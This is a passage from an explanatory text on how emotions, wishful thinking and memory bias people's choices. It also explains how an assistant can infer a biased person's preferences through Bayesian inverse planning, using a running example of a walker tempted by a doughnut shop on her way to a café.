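CRⱼ is the certain reward if the person took it on choice j. If she gambled instead, EVⱼ is the gamble's expected value and RPEⱼ is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the gamble paid and its expected value. The factor γ makes older events count for less. If γ is 0.5, a surprise three choices ago has an eighth of the effect of the same surprise now.

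Happiness depended on recent expectations and surprises, and the total a person had won had little effect. The same equation fitted the answers of 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. According to this model, if a walker expects a good meal and gets one, surprise adds nothing to her happiness. An assistant that can see only her mood will learn more about how the meal compared with her expectations than about how good it was.

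Mood can then alter what she learns. Eran Eldar and Yael Niv reported in 2015 that some people, mostly those who described their moods as unstable, came to prefer slot machines they had played after a lucky win to equally good ones they had played after a loss. They modelled this by multiplying each reward by fᵐ, where m is mood and f is above 1 for such people. If the walker were like this, she would overrate whatever she ate in a good mood. Overrating her meals would lift her mood further, which would make her overrate them more, until ordinary meals disappointed her and the cycle reversed.

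### Is emotion a mistake?

Each of these models treats calm calculation as the standard and emotion as a departure from it. Volz and Hertwig (2016) object that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and that the reasonableness of their influence depends on how well they fit the environment. Even Loewenstein, who writes about self-destructive behaviour, points out that children born unable to feel pain need constant watching. In his view, visceral states serve people well when moderate but badly when intense. Moderate fear, for example, leads people to take precautions, while extreme fear causes panic or paralysis.

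The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the stronger claim that people without normal emotions make bad decisions. In his account, bodily reactions mark options as good or bad based on past experience, and these somatic markers steer people away from harm before they have reasoned about the choice. Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested this with the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry penalties of $1,250 in every ten cards, so ten cards lose $250 overall. The other two pay $50 a card and carry penalties of $250 in every ten, so ten cards gain $250 overall. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that links emotion to decisions, tend to stay with the worse ones.

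In 1997 Bechara and colleagues measured sweating in ten healthy players and six patients. The healthy players began to sweat before drawing from a bad deck, and began to avoid it, while they still could not say what was wrong with it. The patients never showed this anticipatory sweating. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but still drew from them.

Later experiments weakened the case for unconscious markers. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions in 2004 and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they favoured them. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players first have to unlearn a preference. When they shuffled the decks to remove that opening run, patients with the same damage did as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients have trouble revising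 what they have learned. A modeller can also reproduce gradual learning in this task with a running average of each deck's payoffs, without any bodily signal. The task does not show that good decisions need emotion, though it remains plausible that emotion helps.

The economist Robert Frank offered a different defence of emotion in 1988, using game theory to argue that anger and gratitude can benefit people by acting as commitments. Suppose a thief can take 10 from a woman, and she can retaliate by giving up another 15 to make him lose 30. Once the theft has happened, retaliating only makes her worse off, so a thief who knows that she always calculates coolly will steal. If he knows that she will be too angry to calculate, he expects a net loss of 20 and leaves her alone. Her temper means that she loses 25 when a thief misjudges her and steals anyway, and nothing otherwise, instead of losing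 10 every time. She is therefore better off with it as long as thieves misjudge her less than 40 per cent of the time. Gratitude can work in the same way, since people are more willing to do favours for someone who will feel bound to return them.

A commenter on *Representing Irrationality in Game Theory* objected to calling emotional choices irrational. Lee replied that the utilities are already supposed to count every benefit, including any that an emotion brings. On this view, an emotion is rational if it leads to the action with the highest utility and irrational otherwise.

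This reply works where the benefit follows from the action. If other thieves hear about the retaliation and stay away, that benefit can be included in the utility of retaliating. But in a single encounter that nobody hears about, the woman only loses 15 by retaliating. She benefits from being known as someone who would retaliate, and only when the thief decides not to steal. No utility assigned to retaliating can represent that benefit. A modeller has to compare dispositions, including how others respond to them, before comparing actions.

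Giving revenge a positive utility once she is angry is enough to predict her. A 2005 experiment by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser suggests that part of this utility comes from expressing the anger. In their game, one person proposed how to split some money, and if the other refused, neither got anything. When the proposer offered a fifth or less, 60 per cent of responders refused, but only 32 per cent refused when they could send the proposer a written message with their decision.

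## Adding the pull of goals and wishes on belief

Wishes, like emotions, can distort the walker's beliefs. She would enjoy her doughnut more if she thought it harmless, which gives her a motive to think so. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes two aims a person may have when reasoning. Someone who wants to be accurate uses the beliefs and methods she considers most appropriate, while someone who wants to reach a particular conclusion uses those most likely to lead there. Psychologists call the second case motivated reasoning. Wishful thinking is motivated reasoning towards the conclusion that things will turn out well. According to Kunda, though, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it.

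The walker needs something to be wishful about, so the after-effect of eating the doughnut is now uncertain. One step after eating it, she feels either ill, with a utility of −8, or fine, with a utility of 0. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected utility at that step is still −4.

### Belief tilted by payoff

The simplest model multiplies the probability of each state of the world by a factor that grows with its utility:

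p′(s) ∝ p(s) × exp(ω × u(s))

*Priors and Desires* (Mayraz, 2011) derives this formula from a few assumptions, one of which is that adding the same amount to every payoff changes no belief. Here p is what the person would believe if she had no stake in the matter, and ω is her optimism, which is negative for a pessimist. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with the payoff in place of the evidence. It cannot change a belief she holds with certainty.

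With ω = 0.25, illness gets a weight of 0.5 × e⁻² = 0.068, and feeling fine keeps its weight of 0.5. The believed chance of illness falls from 0.50 to 0.12, and the expected harm shrinks from −4 to about −0.95.

That raises the doughnut's value at the door from 4 to 7.05, still less than the café's 9. Even if she were certain to feel fine, the doughnut would be worth only 8, so wishful thinking alone never leads her into the shop, but it can when combined with present bias. At the average β of 0.75, present bias alone makes the café worth 6.75 and the doughnut 5. Adding the tilted belief raises the doughnut to 7.28, and she goes in.

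Chan and colleagues represent optimism by putting the same formula into the Bellman equation, using the next reward plus the value of the next state as the utility. They apply it separately to each action the person considers, which makes every gamble look better than it is. In Mayraz's model, by contrast, beliefs depend only on the stake the walker already has. If she is set on the café, whether doughnuts cause illness doesn't affect her, so her belief stays at 0.50 and she walks past. If she eats a doughnut every morning, she has a stake in doughnuts being harmless, and she keeps going in. Two walkers with the same utilities and present bias can therefore settle into opposite habits.

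Asking her opinion of doughnuts just before and just after she buys one would help show which version fits. A 1968 study by Robert Knox and James Inkster did something similar at a racetrack. People were more confident in their horse after placing the bet than before, although they had learned nothing new about it.

The formula also predicts, strangely, that telling her the illness is worse would make her worry less. If illness had a utility of −16 instead of −8, the believed chance would drop to 0.02 and the expected harm would shrink to −0.29. Raising the true chance of illness from 0.50 to 0.75 would make her worry more, since the expected harm would grow to −2.3. Mayraz uses the same reasoning to explain why harsher punishments seem to deter crime less than a higher chance of getting caught.

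### Beliefs that balance comfort against mistakes

In the payoff-tilt model, the size of the bias does not depend on how much damage it does. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, make it depend on exactly that. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism brings pleasure now at the price of worse decisions. In this model a person holds whatever beliefs maximise her average well-being over time, including the pleasure of anticipation. If she chooses at one moment and gets the outcome at the next, this average is

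W = ½ × [ Ê(u) + E(u) ]

where Ê is the expectation under her own beliefs and E the expectation under the true probabilities. She chooses whichever action has the highest Ê(u). Brunnermeier and Parker treat the balancing as unconscious, so she does not know that her beliefs are biased.

Suppose the café is closed and the alternative to the doughnut is a sandwich of known value. If the walker convinces herself that the doughnut is harmless, she looks forward to 8 and on average gets 4, so W is 6. She therefore deceives herself whenever the sandwich is worth less than 6. If it is worth 6.5, she stays realistic enough to take the sandwich, whereas a walker with the payoff tilt values the doughnut at 7.05 and takes that. If there is no sandwich either, self-deception cannot lead her to a worse choice, so she believes the doughnut is perfectly safe. Mayraz objects that such models make the bias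 extreme when little is at stake and remove it when a lot is.

Brunnermeier and Parker show that a little optimism usually leaves people better off when they are choosing an amount, such as how much to invest. When the bias is small, the pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to it, but the loss from choosing a slightly wrong amount grows with the square of the bias.

Changing one's mind may also take mental effort, whatever the belief. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models belief revision with both a utility for holding a belief and a penalty for the mental effort of revising it. Its simulations produce confirmation bias, one-sided searches for evidence and polarised attitudes. The simulations show that this effort could cause such patterns, but not that it does so in people.

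### Selective memory

Neither formula explains how people manage to believe what suits them. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) attribute the distortion to attention and memory. A person who receives bad news may later forget it or remember it as good news. Suppose half of the walker's doughnuts have made her ill, and she remembers half of those mornings as fine. If she trusts her memory, she puts the chance of illness at 0.25. If she knows about the habit, she realises that one in three of her "fine" mornings was really a bad one. She can then work out the right overall rate, though each morning she has misremembered still seems better than it was.

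In this account, people deceive themselves for comfort and for motivation. Someone with weak self-control may work harder if she overrates what effort will bring her. The account also predicts that people will avoid information, which someone who only wanted to decide well would have no reason to do. For example, many people at risk of Huntington's disease decline a free and accurate test.

Bénabou and Tirole point to several signs that an error is motivated. Its direction changes with the motive, so an athlete may underrate her talent if that makes her train. Challenging the belief makes people angry. Being good at reasoning does not protect people from the error. In work by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who scored high on reasoning tests were less prone to self-serving errors on neutral questions but more prone to them on climate change and gun control.

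### Learning faster from welcome news

When a person makes the same choice many times, a modeller can put the bias into how fast she learns. After each outcome R, she moves her estimate Q of an option's value part of the way towards it:

Q ← Q + α × (R − Q)

The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that the walker closes. An optimist has a higher rate for outcomes better than expected (α₊) than for worse ones (α₋). The walker's estimate of the harm then settles around −8 × α₋/(α₊ + α₋). Equal rates give the correct −4. If she learns three times as fast from good surprises as from bad ones, she arrives at −2. She would have to learn 7.4 times as fast to reach the −0.95 that the payoff tilt gives.

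Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, fitted such learning rates to people choosing repeatedly between two options. Twenty participants saw only the result of the option they chose, and learned more from good surprises than from bad ones. Another 20 also saw what the other option would have paid. They learned more from that option's bad results than from its good ones, the opposite of what a simple preference for good news would predict. A model with one rate for results that confirmed the choice and another for results that contradicted it fitted this group best.

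News can confirm a belief without being welcome. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* reports that people learned faster from outcomes that matched a cue, even when the cue warned of more pain. If a walker expects to feel ill, a confirmation bias would make her learn most from her bad mornings, while optimism would make her learn most from her good ones.

The size of the learning bias is disputed because other habits can look similar, such as some people's tendency to repeat their last choice whatever the outcome. When *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* accounted for this repetition in the data of Palminteri and colleagues, the preference for good news in the first group almost disappeared. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) found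 that, in the pooled results of several experiments, the same correction reduced the confirmation bias but did not remove it.

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, raises a different problem. A Bayesian estimating a fixed probability learns more and more slowly, with a rate such as 1/(t + 3) after t observations. Fitting constant but unequal rates to this unbiased learner makes her look biased. Cecchi and Palminteri (2025), in *Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates*, reanalysed six datasets and found that models with a bias still did better. Godara (2026), in *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, answers that they tested only some of the ways rates can change over time. He also shows that a person's fitted rates in one kind of task barely predict her rates in another. Some bias probably remains in the group averages, but an agent should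 not treat a person's fitted rates as a lasting trait.

*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* notes that a confirmation bias in learning can even be useful. For example, suppose a person chooses repeatedly between an option that pays 1 three times in four and another that pays 1 only one time in four. She sees both results but learns three times as fast from those that confirm her choice. While she picks the better option, her estimates settle near 0.9 and 0.1 instead of the true averages of 0.75 and 0.25, so she is less likely to switch by mistake. While she picks the worse one, both estimates drift towards 0.5, so she does not get stuck with it.

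### Does fear make people hopeful?

The best evidence that wishes change beliefs comes from Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In the first of their five experiments, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for a fraction of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, one of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock. Answers had no effect on the shock, and the researchers paid for accuracy, so people did best to report what they saw. They were about 4 percentage points less accurate when the pattern had the tilt linked to the shock. In three further experiments, which replaced the shock with a loss of money, the gap ranged from 4 to 17 points.

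Engelmann and colleagues checked other explanations. If fear merely made people careless, accuracy should have been highest when there was no threat, but it was between the levels in the two threat conditions. The gap was also about as large among people who correctly said afterwards that their answers could not affect the losses.

They had derived their predictions from a model in which the belief moves in the hopeful direction by

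shift = σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here Z is how bad the outcome is, q is its probability after a threatening pattern, σ is the person's anxiety about it, M is the pay for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of self-deception, which is greater when the evidence is clear. As predicted, wishful thinking was stronger for patterns that were harder to read. However, raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased wishful thinking by less than 3 points, which could have been chance. This result also counts against the payoff tilt, under which a fifty-fold increase in stakes should have a large effect.

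Higher pay for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments, though people took longer to answer. In the fourth, people judged whether an array had more red or blue dots, by counting if they wished. Higher pay did reduce the bias among those who sometimes counted. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the clarity of the evidence, but not beyond it, much as Kunda proposed. A modeller could represent this as a fixed shift in belief towards the hoped-for outcome, with a cap that gets lower as the evidence gets clearer.

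The shift should be small. Averaged over the four experiments, accuracy was 78.1 per cent for safe patterns and 69.8 per cent for threatening ones. If these figures are treated as beliefs, the threat moved the odds by a factor of about 1.24 in either direction from the midpoint. By contrast, an ω of 0.25 moves the walker's odds by a factor of 7.4. With a factor of 1.24, she would put the chance of illness at 0.45 and the expected harm at −3.6, and she would go in only if her β were below 0.64, close to the 0.62 without wishful thinking. The effect varied a lot between experiments, so these figures are rough.

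Hope of gain seems to influence belief less than fear of loss does. The fifth experiment described the same payments to 600 people either as losses or as missed gains. People showed about 14 points of wishful thinking in the loss version and about 5 points of pessimism in the gain version. Earlier experiments on money mostly used gains, which may be why their results disagree. In one of them, Mayraz found that people's forecasts of asset prices leaned towards the prices that would pay them more, but a later study found the opposite.

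### The Bayesian reply

Two people may draw different conclusions from the same report because they started from different beliefs or trust the source to different degrees, rather than because of what they wish were true. Suppose a stranger who is equally likely to be always right or always wrong says that doughnuts make people ill. One listener already thought this 20 per cent likely, and the other 80 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the first now thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the stranger is right, the second thinks there is an 80 per cent chance, and neither changes her mind about doughnuts. An onlooker might mistake their different judgements of the stranger for wishful thinking.

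The same reply applies to a well-known 2011 finding by Tali Sharot and colleagues that people revise their estimates of future misfortunes more after good news than after bad. Critics showed that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce this pattern, and Jason Burton and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022 for life events that were neither good nor bad. Experiments on people's beliefs about their own intelligence or performance have had mixed results. Some found stronger responses to good news, while others found no difference or stronger responses to bad news.

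Researchers can separate the effect of a wish from that of a prior if they know what people believed beforehand. The economist Michael Thaler asked people to guess the answer to a question about politics or their own performance. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them whether the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. If someone thinks her guess is equally likely to be too high or too low, neither message is evidence about the source, so a Bayesian would trust both equally. Participants put more trust in messages that favoured their own party or performance, which different priors cannot explain.

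Another method is to keep the information the same and change only what people stand to gain. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, showed people a ball drawn from one of two urns and asked how likely it was that the urn was X. In some rounds the two urns paid the same, and in others X paid more. The ball could be evidence for or against X, depending on which of two carts the urn was in, and participants did not know which. More than 60 per cent averaged over the two possibilities, as Bayes' rule requires. About 17 per cent relied only on the cart that best fitted the ball.

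When X paid more, belief in X rose by 1.7 percentage points overall, but by 0.5 among those who averaged the explanations and 8.4 among those who picked one. Suppose the walker felt queasy after a doughnut, and one explanation puts the chance that doughnuts harm her at 0.9 while an equally good one puts it at 0.1. If she averages them, her belief is 0.5 and a slight wish changes it only slightly. If she picks one, the same wish can move her belief from 0.9 to 0.1.

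### When to include a wish

If the walker's stake never changes, a goal term does not improve the model's predictions. A plain prior of 0.12 predicts the same behaviour as a prior of 0.50 with ω = 0.25, and it uses one fewer parameter. The two models also respond to evidence in the same way. After she reads a study whose result is four times as likely if doughnuts cause illness than if they don't, her belief rises from 0.12 to 0.35 in both. It would rise less if she discounted unwelcome news, so an agent that sees how she reacts to such a study can tell whether it needs a model of biased learning.

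The plain prior fails when her interests change. If she wins a month of free doughnuts, the plain prior predicts no change in her opinion of them, whereas the payoff tilt predicts that she will start to think they are safer. An agent needs the goal term to predict her beliefs through such a change. It should estimate the term's size from her own behaviour, because people differ. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, a person's wishful thinking in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half, and some people were consistently pessimistic.

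The evidence for a goal term is strongest when the outcome is frightening and the information about it is unclear. How soon people expect to learn the truth may also matter. Christoph Drobner reported in 2022 that people updated optimistically when they did not expect to learn the answer soon, and neutrally when they did. The walker eats a doughnut and finds out one step later whether it has made her ill, so a prior that she updates each morning should describe her well enough. If the harm were heart disease in thirty years, there would be better reason to include the wish in the model.

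## Inferring what a biased person wants

An agent watching the walker can see where she goes, but not what she values, what she believes or how strongly doughnuts tempt her. It can work backwards from her route, using a model of her planning, to the combination of wants, beliefs and biases that best explains it. This method, called Bayesian inverse planning, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

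### Running the model backwards

The modeller starts with a forward model of a biased planner, such as the hyperbolic one. Given a full description of a person, the model must yield the probability of each action she might take. Call this description θ. It includes her utilities, her beliefs and the strength of her biases. The modeller then gives every θ a prior probability, P(θ), for how plausible it is before the agent has seen her do anything. For each θ, the agent multiplies together the probabilities of the actions she actually took, which gives the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two:

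P(θ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, θ)

The result is a joint posterior, a probability for every combination of wants, beliefs and biases. The agent finds the probability that she prefers the café by adding up the probabilities of every combination in which she does.

Suppose the doughnut shop has a second branch two steps from the walker's starting point, in the opposite direction from the café. One morning she ignores it, sets off towards the café and goes into the original branch on the way. The agent gives three explanations equal priors. The likelihoods here are invented.

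| Explanation | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, prefers doughnuts | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Rational, prefers the café, slipped at the door | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Prefers the café, gave in to temptation | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A rational doughnut lover would usually have gone to the nearer branch, so the likelihood for that hypothesis is low. Adding the two café rows, the agent assigns a probability of 0.87 to the walker preferring the café. If it had left out temptation, that probability would be 0.05/0.15 = 0.33, and it would have wrongly concluded that she probably prefers doughnuts. After a second identical morning, the probability rises to 0.97 if the agent models temptation and falls to 0.20 if it doesn't.

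The figure of 0.60 depends on the agent already knowing roughly how steeply she discounts. With her usual utilities, a naive hyperbolic walker takes this route only if k is between about 0.31 and 0.47. If k is lower, she resists at the door, and if it is higher, she heads for the nearer branch at once. An agent that considers all values of k from 0 to 2 equally likely gives a probability of only 8 per cent to the values that produce this route. The average likelihood of the temptation explanation then falls to about 0.05, and the probability that she prefers the café falls to one half. Bayes' rule gives less weight to an explanation that fits the behaviour only for a narrow range of parameter values.

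### Doughnuts twice, café once

Evans and colleagues built this kind of inference for a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Their θ contains a person's utility for each restaurant, her beliefs about which ones are open, her discounting constant k and the amount of noise in her choices. It also specifies whether she doesn't discount at all, discounts naively or discounts in a sophisticated way. They gave each component a uniform prior over a limited range, divided the ranges into discrete values and calculated the posterior over all the combinations.

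They wrote the planner as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices that general-purpose software can infer from the program's output. Adding another bias therefore means changing the planner but not the inference method.

In one example, a person heads for the café but ends up at the farther branch of the doughnut shop. Under the model, she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts. In another example, a person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But if that route also leads to the noodle shop, which is closed today, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed, so the posterior assigns probability to both explanations.

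In the most striking case, the person eats doughnuts in two of three episodes and goes to the café in the other, by the longer route. The model nevertheless gives a probability of 0.59, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.05, that she prefers the café. The detour raises the probability because it makes sense for someone who foresees temptation but not for someone who prefers doughnuts. The probability rises further if the prior makes very erratic behaviour less likely. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats her visit to the café as noise, which makes its predictions of her next lunch vague.

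Evans and colleagues then checked whether people reason in the same way. They showed 120 people two episodes that suggested a preference for the café, followed by either the route that ends in the doughnut shop or the detour. People rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the first route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without any background and wrote their own explanations. Their three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same as the model's. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which fits the observed routes only for a narrow range of utilities.

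Finally, 50 people saw the three episodes with two doughnut visits, and 54 per cent of their answers favoured the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interval around the 54 per cent is ±7 points and includes an even split. The share of people who give an answer also doesn't measure how confident a single judge should be. More fundamentally, agreement with human judges shows that the model reasons as people do, but not that either is right, because the people in the grid were invented and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

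### Keeping up with a forgetful person

An assistant that works alongside someone has to update its model of her after every action. This is especially hard if she forgets things, because the assistant has to consider every version of the past she might now remember, and the number of versions grows with each step. Zhu and colleagues handle this with a nested particle filter, in which each particle is a weighted guess. The outer particles are guesses about how fast the person forgets, and each has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses about what she currently remembers.

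After each action, the filter decays every imagined memory at the forgetting rate given by its outer guess. It then computes what a person with that memory would believe and how likely that person would be to take the observed action. The filter gives more weight to memories that make the action likely, and to the forgetting rates that tend to produce those memories.

The forgetful walker, for example, goes into the doughnut shop whenever she has forgotten how satisfied the café meal leaves her. The agent starts with two equally weighted guesses about her chance of forgetting at each step, 0.10 and 0.37, and simulates 100 possible memories for each. By the time she reaches the door, about 27 memories have lost the café's satisfaction at the lower rate and about 75 at the higher rate. When she goes in, the agent discards the memories that still include it. The weight of the higher rate rises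 from 0.5 to 75/102, or 0.74. The agent has also learned that she has forgotten the satisfaction this morning, so it knows that a reminder could help.

Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on simulated people in their T-shaped maze, with forgetting rates from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, the estimated rate was wrong by less than 0.01 on average, and most of the improvement came within the first 20 to 30 steps. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the posterior was temporarily split between 0.4 and 0.6, which lead to similar behaviour. If the agent had used only the posterior's average at that point, it would have settled on an intermediate rate that matched neither.

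They also trained an assistant to use these estimates. It was given the location of the goal but not what the person remembered. At each step it could do nothing, remind her of what she had seen for a small penalty, or tell her what to do for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories alone and to remind moderately forgetful people, often just before they had to choose an arm of the maze. People who forgot almost everything would have forgotten a reminder immediately, so the assistant mostly told them which way to go.

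These results are for the best case, since every simulated person forgot in exactly the way the filter assumed and the agent knew the rules of the maze. The agent also knew what the person wanted, so the experiments test whether it can infer a memory limit rather than a preference.

### What a driver fails to notice

People can also plan badly because they overlook something. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who first picks a set C of objects to attend to and then plans perfectly, as if nothing else were on the road. The probability that she picks C is

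P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + Σᵢ λᵢnᵢ(C) )

V(C) is how well the resulting plan does on the real road. |C| is the number of objects in the set, which represents the effort of attending to them. The term nᵢ(C) counts the objects of type i, such as ice patches, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing them, or towards ignoring them if λᵢ is negative. To estimate the biases, the agent sums the probability of the observed driving over every possible C and looks for the values of λ that maximize the sum. This gives a single best estimate instead of a posterior.

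In a simple grid world, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and 125 trips for each. They could recover the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but not the bias about parked cars. The formula suggests that the 100-point penalty for hitting a parked car was too large for the simulated biases to outweigh. If ignoring the car would certainly cause a crash, noticing it is worth at least 99 points after subtracting the penalty for attention. The simulated biases ranged only from −50 to 50, so every driver would notice the car and behave alike. The penalty for hitting a cone is 10 points, so a bias of −10 is enough to make a driver overlook the cone about three times in four.

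The model assumes that high stakes override people's biases, so behaviour is most informative about a bias when mistakes have minor consequences. This is a problem because drivers do sometimes crash into things they failed to notice, and an agent using this model would have trouble learning which drivers are prone to it.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain a driver who ignores ice with a method that assumes she notices everything. The method could explain her driving only by inferring that she likes driving on ice. Even when it could adjust her randomness and discounting too, its best imitation drove more erratically than she did and sometimes missed the goal. She crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the imitation crossed one and mostly avoided the other. The method misjudged what she wanted and also predicted her driving poorly, so an agent could have detected the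 problem by checking its predictions.

They then simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving-car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and the simulated drivers had biases about how those vehicles were moving. The method recovered these biases reliably from as few as 80 trips per driver, or 12 minutes of driving. Each driver attended to one vehicle for the whole trip, and the agent was again given the driver's goals.

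### People who are still learning what they like

All these methods assume that a person already knows her own preferences. Someone new to the street might buy several doughnuts before she discovers that she prefers the café. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer while she is still learning. Their results are mathematical and depend on how the person learns.

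The person may be a no-regret learner, meaning that the average gap between what she gets and what the best single option would have given her shrinks to zero. An observer can then find her favourite nearly as fast as she does by assuming that her last choice is the option she likes best. If the best option is worth at most 1 more than the worst, the observer's total loss from following this rule exceeds hers by at most 1.

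The observer may never learn how she ranks everything else. If she eats at the café every day, she might find all other food worthless or like everything equally, and watching her eat there more often won't reveal which. An assistant that has inferred only her favourite can't reliably recommend an alternative when the café is closed.

She may instead keep making Boltzmann errors while her estimates of the options improve. An observer can then use her errors to infer how much more she values one option than another, because she chooses slightly worse options more often than much worse ones. If she chooses the café on 70 per cent of days and doughnuts on 20 per cent, the café is worth ln(0.70/0.20)/β, or 1.25/β, more to her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that estimates based on such frequencies become accurate in the long run if she learns fast enough for her early mistakes to become a negligible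 share of the record.

This method requires the observer to know β and the person's errors to be random, so it fails if temptation consistently biases her choices in the same direction. A model of a tempted person who is still learning would need both parts. The paper leaves more realistic learners to future work.

### Separating preferences from beliefs

Economists have been inferring preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. They call their models dynamic discrete choice, because in each period a person picks one of a few options and considers how that choice will affect her later options. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these models lead to nearly the same equations as the methods from computer science, including the Boltzmann formula for choices.

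In the economists' models, the person always picks what is best for her at that moment, and her choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. For example, the walker may have gone into the doughnut shop because a friend was waving from the window. An agent that treats the visit as a mistake might try to correct her, whereas one that suspects a hidden reason should leave her alone.

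These methods can handle very large amounts of data. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved its route recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent.

Beliefs make it harder to infer what a person wants from what she does. She may avoid a noodle shop because she dislikes noodles or because she thinks it is closed. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption removes the ambiguity by ruling out false beliefs, including the kind that Evans and colleagues set out to detect.

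Another approach is to study situations where the person's goal is already known, such as a tennis player serving to win a game. Axel Anderson and colleagues used this in 2025 to infer what professional players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning, and they attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. An assistant usually cannot treat the reward as known, because everyday choices such as what to eat for lunch have no agreed score.

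*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much effort to put into learning about their options. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher can recover the cost of that effort and part of a person's utilities without knowing her beliefs. The rest of the utilities are hard to recover unless the researcher knows something about those beliefs. Once all the utilities are known, the researcher can infer her beliefs from her choices, even if the beliefs are mistaken. This works in principle, but the researcher still needs another source for the missing information about utilities or beliefs.

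Rawat and Rust point out that researchers have still done relatively little to apply either field's methods to people who cannot optimise perfectly, or to tell whether a poor choice comes from that inability or from a false belief.

### When the data cannot decide

Bayesian inference produces a posterior even when the behaviour contains no information about the preference being inferred. If the person in Evans and colleagues' grid does not believe that the noodle shop is open, her route is equally likely whether she loves noodles or hates them. The agent's posterior over how much she likes noodles is then the same as its prior.

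A simple check is to repeat the calculation with a different prior. In the example with two doughnut branches, suppose the agent gives temptation a prior probability of 0.05 and splits the rest equally between the two rational explanations. The probability that the walker prefers the café then drops from 0.87 to 0.53, so one morning is not enough to determine what the walker prefers. After a second identical morning the probability rises to 0.80, so in this case more data soon outweigh the prior.

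In other cases, more data of the same kind never help. Suppose the agent sees the walker only at the shop door, where she goes in half the time. It knows her utilities for the doughnut but not the café's total value C or her present bias β (the quasi-hyperbolic one). If β is the only discounting, the doughnut is worth 8 − 4β to her at the door and the café βC. They are equal whenever

β × (C + 4) = 8

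This holds if C is 6 and β is 0.80, if C is 9 and β is 0.62, or if C is 12 and β is 0.50. On a graph of the posterior, these pairs lie along a ridge. Observing another thousand mornings at the door would narrow the ridge but not shorten it, and only the prior determines which point on it looks most likely. Separate estimates of C and β would hide this relationship, so the agent should examine the two together.

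Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that different combinations of present bias β and the ordinary discount factor δ can fit the same choices almost equally well. An outcome one period away has a weight of βδ, and an outcome two periods away has a weight of βδ². For a person with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.8, these weights are 0.60 and 0.48. For a person with β = 0.67 and δ = 0.9, they are 0.60 and 0.54. Choices between the present and the next period cannot distinguish these two people, and choices over longer periods distinguish them only slightly.

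They also prove that for any values of β and δ, some set of utilities fits the choices perfectly, so a researcher needs an extra assumption. They assume that some things change a person's future prospects without changing what she gets from an option today. For example, the price of a rival brand of margarine may affect what she expects to pay next week, but not how much she enjoys the brand she buys now. With two suitable assumptions of this kind, β and δ can usually be determined in theory. In their simulations, however, they could estimate the product βδ precisely, but not β and δ separately.

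Simulations like these are useful before an agent is used with real people. The modeller invents people with known biases, generates their behaviour and checks whether the method recovers the right values. Banerjee and colleagues discovered the problem with parked cars this way.

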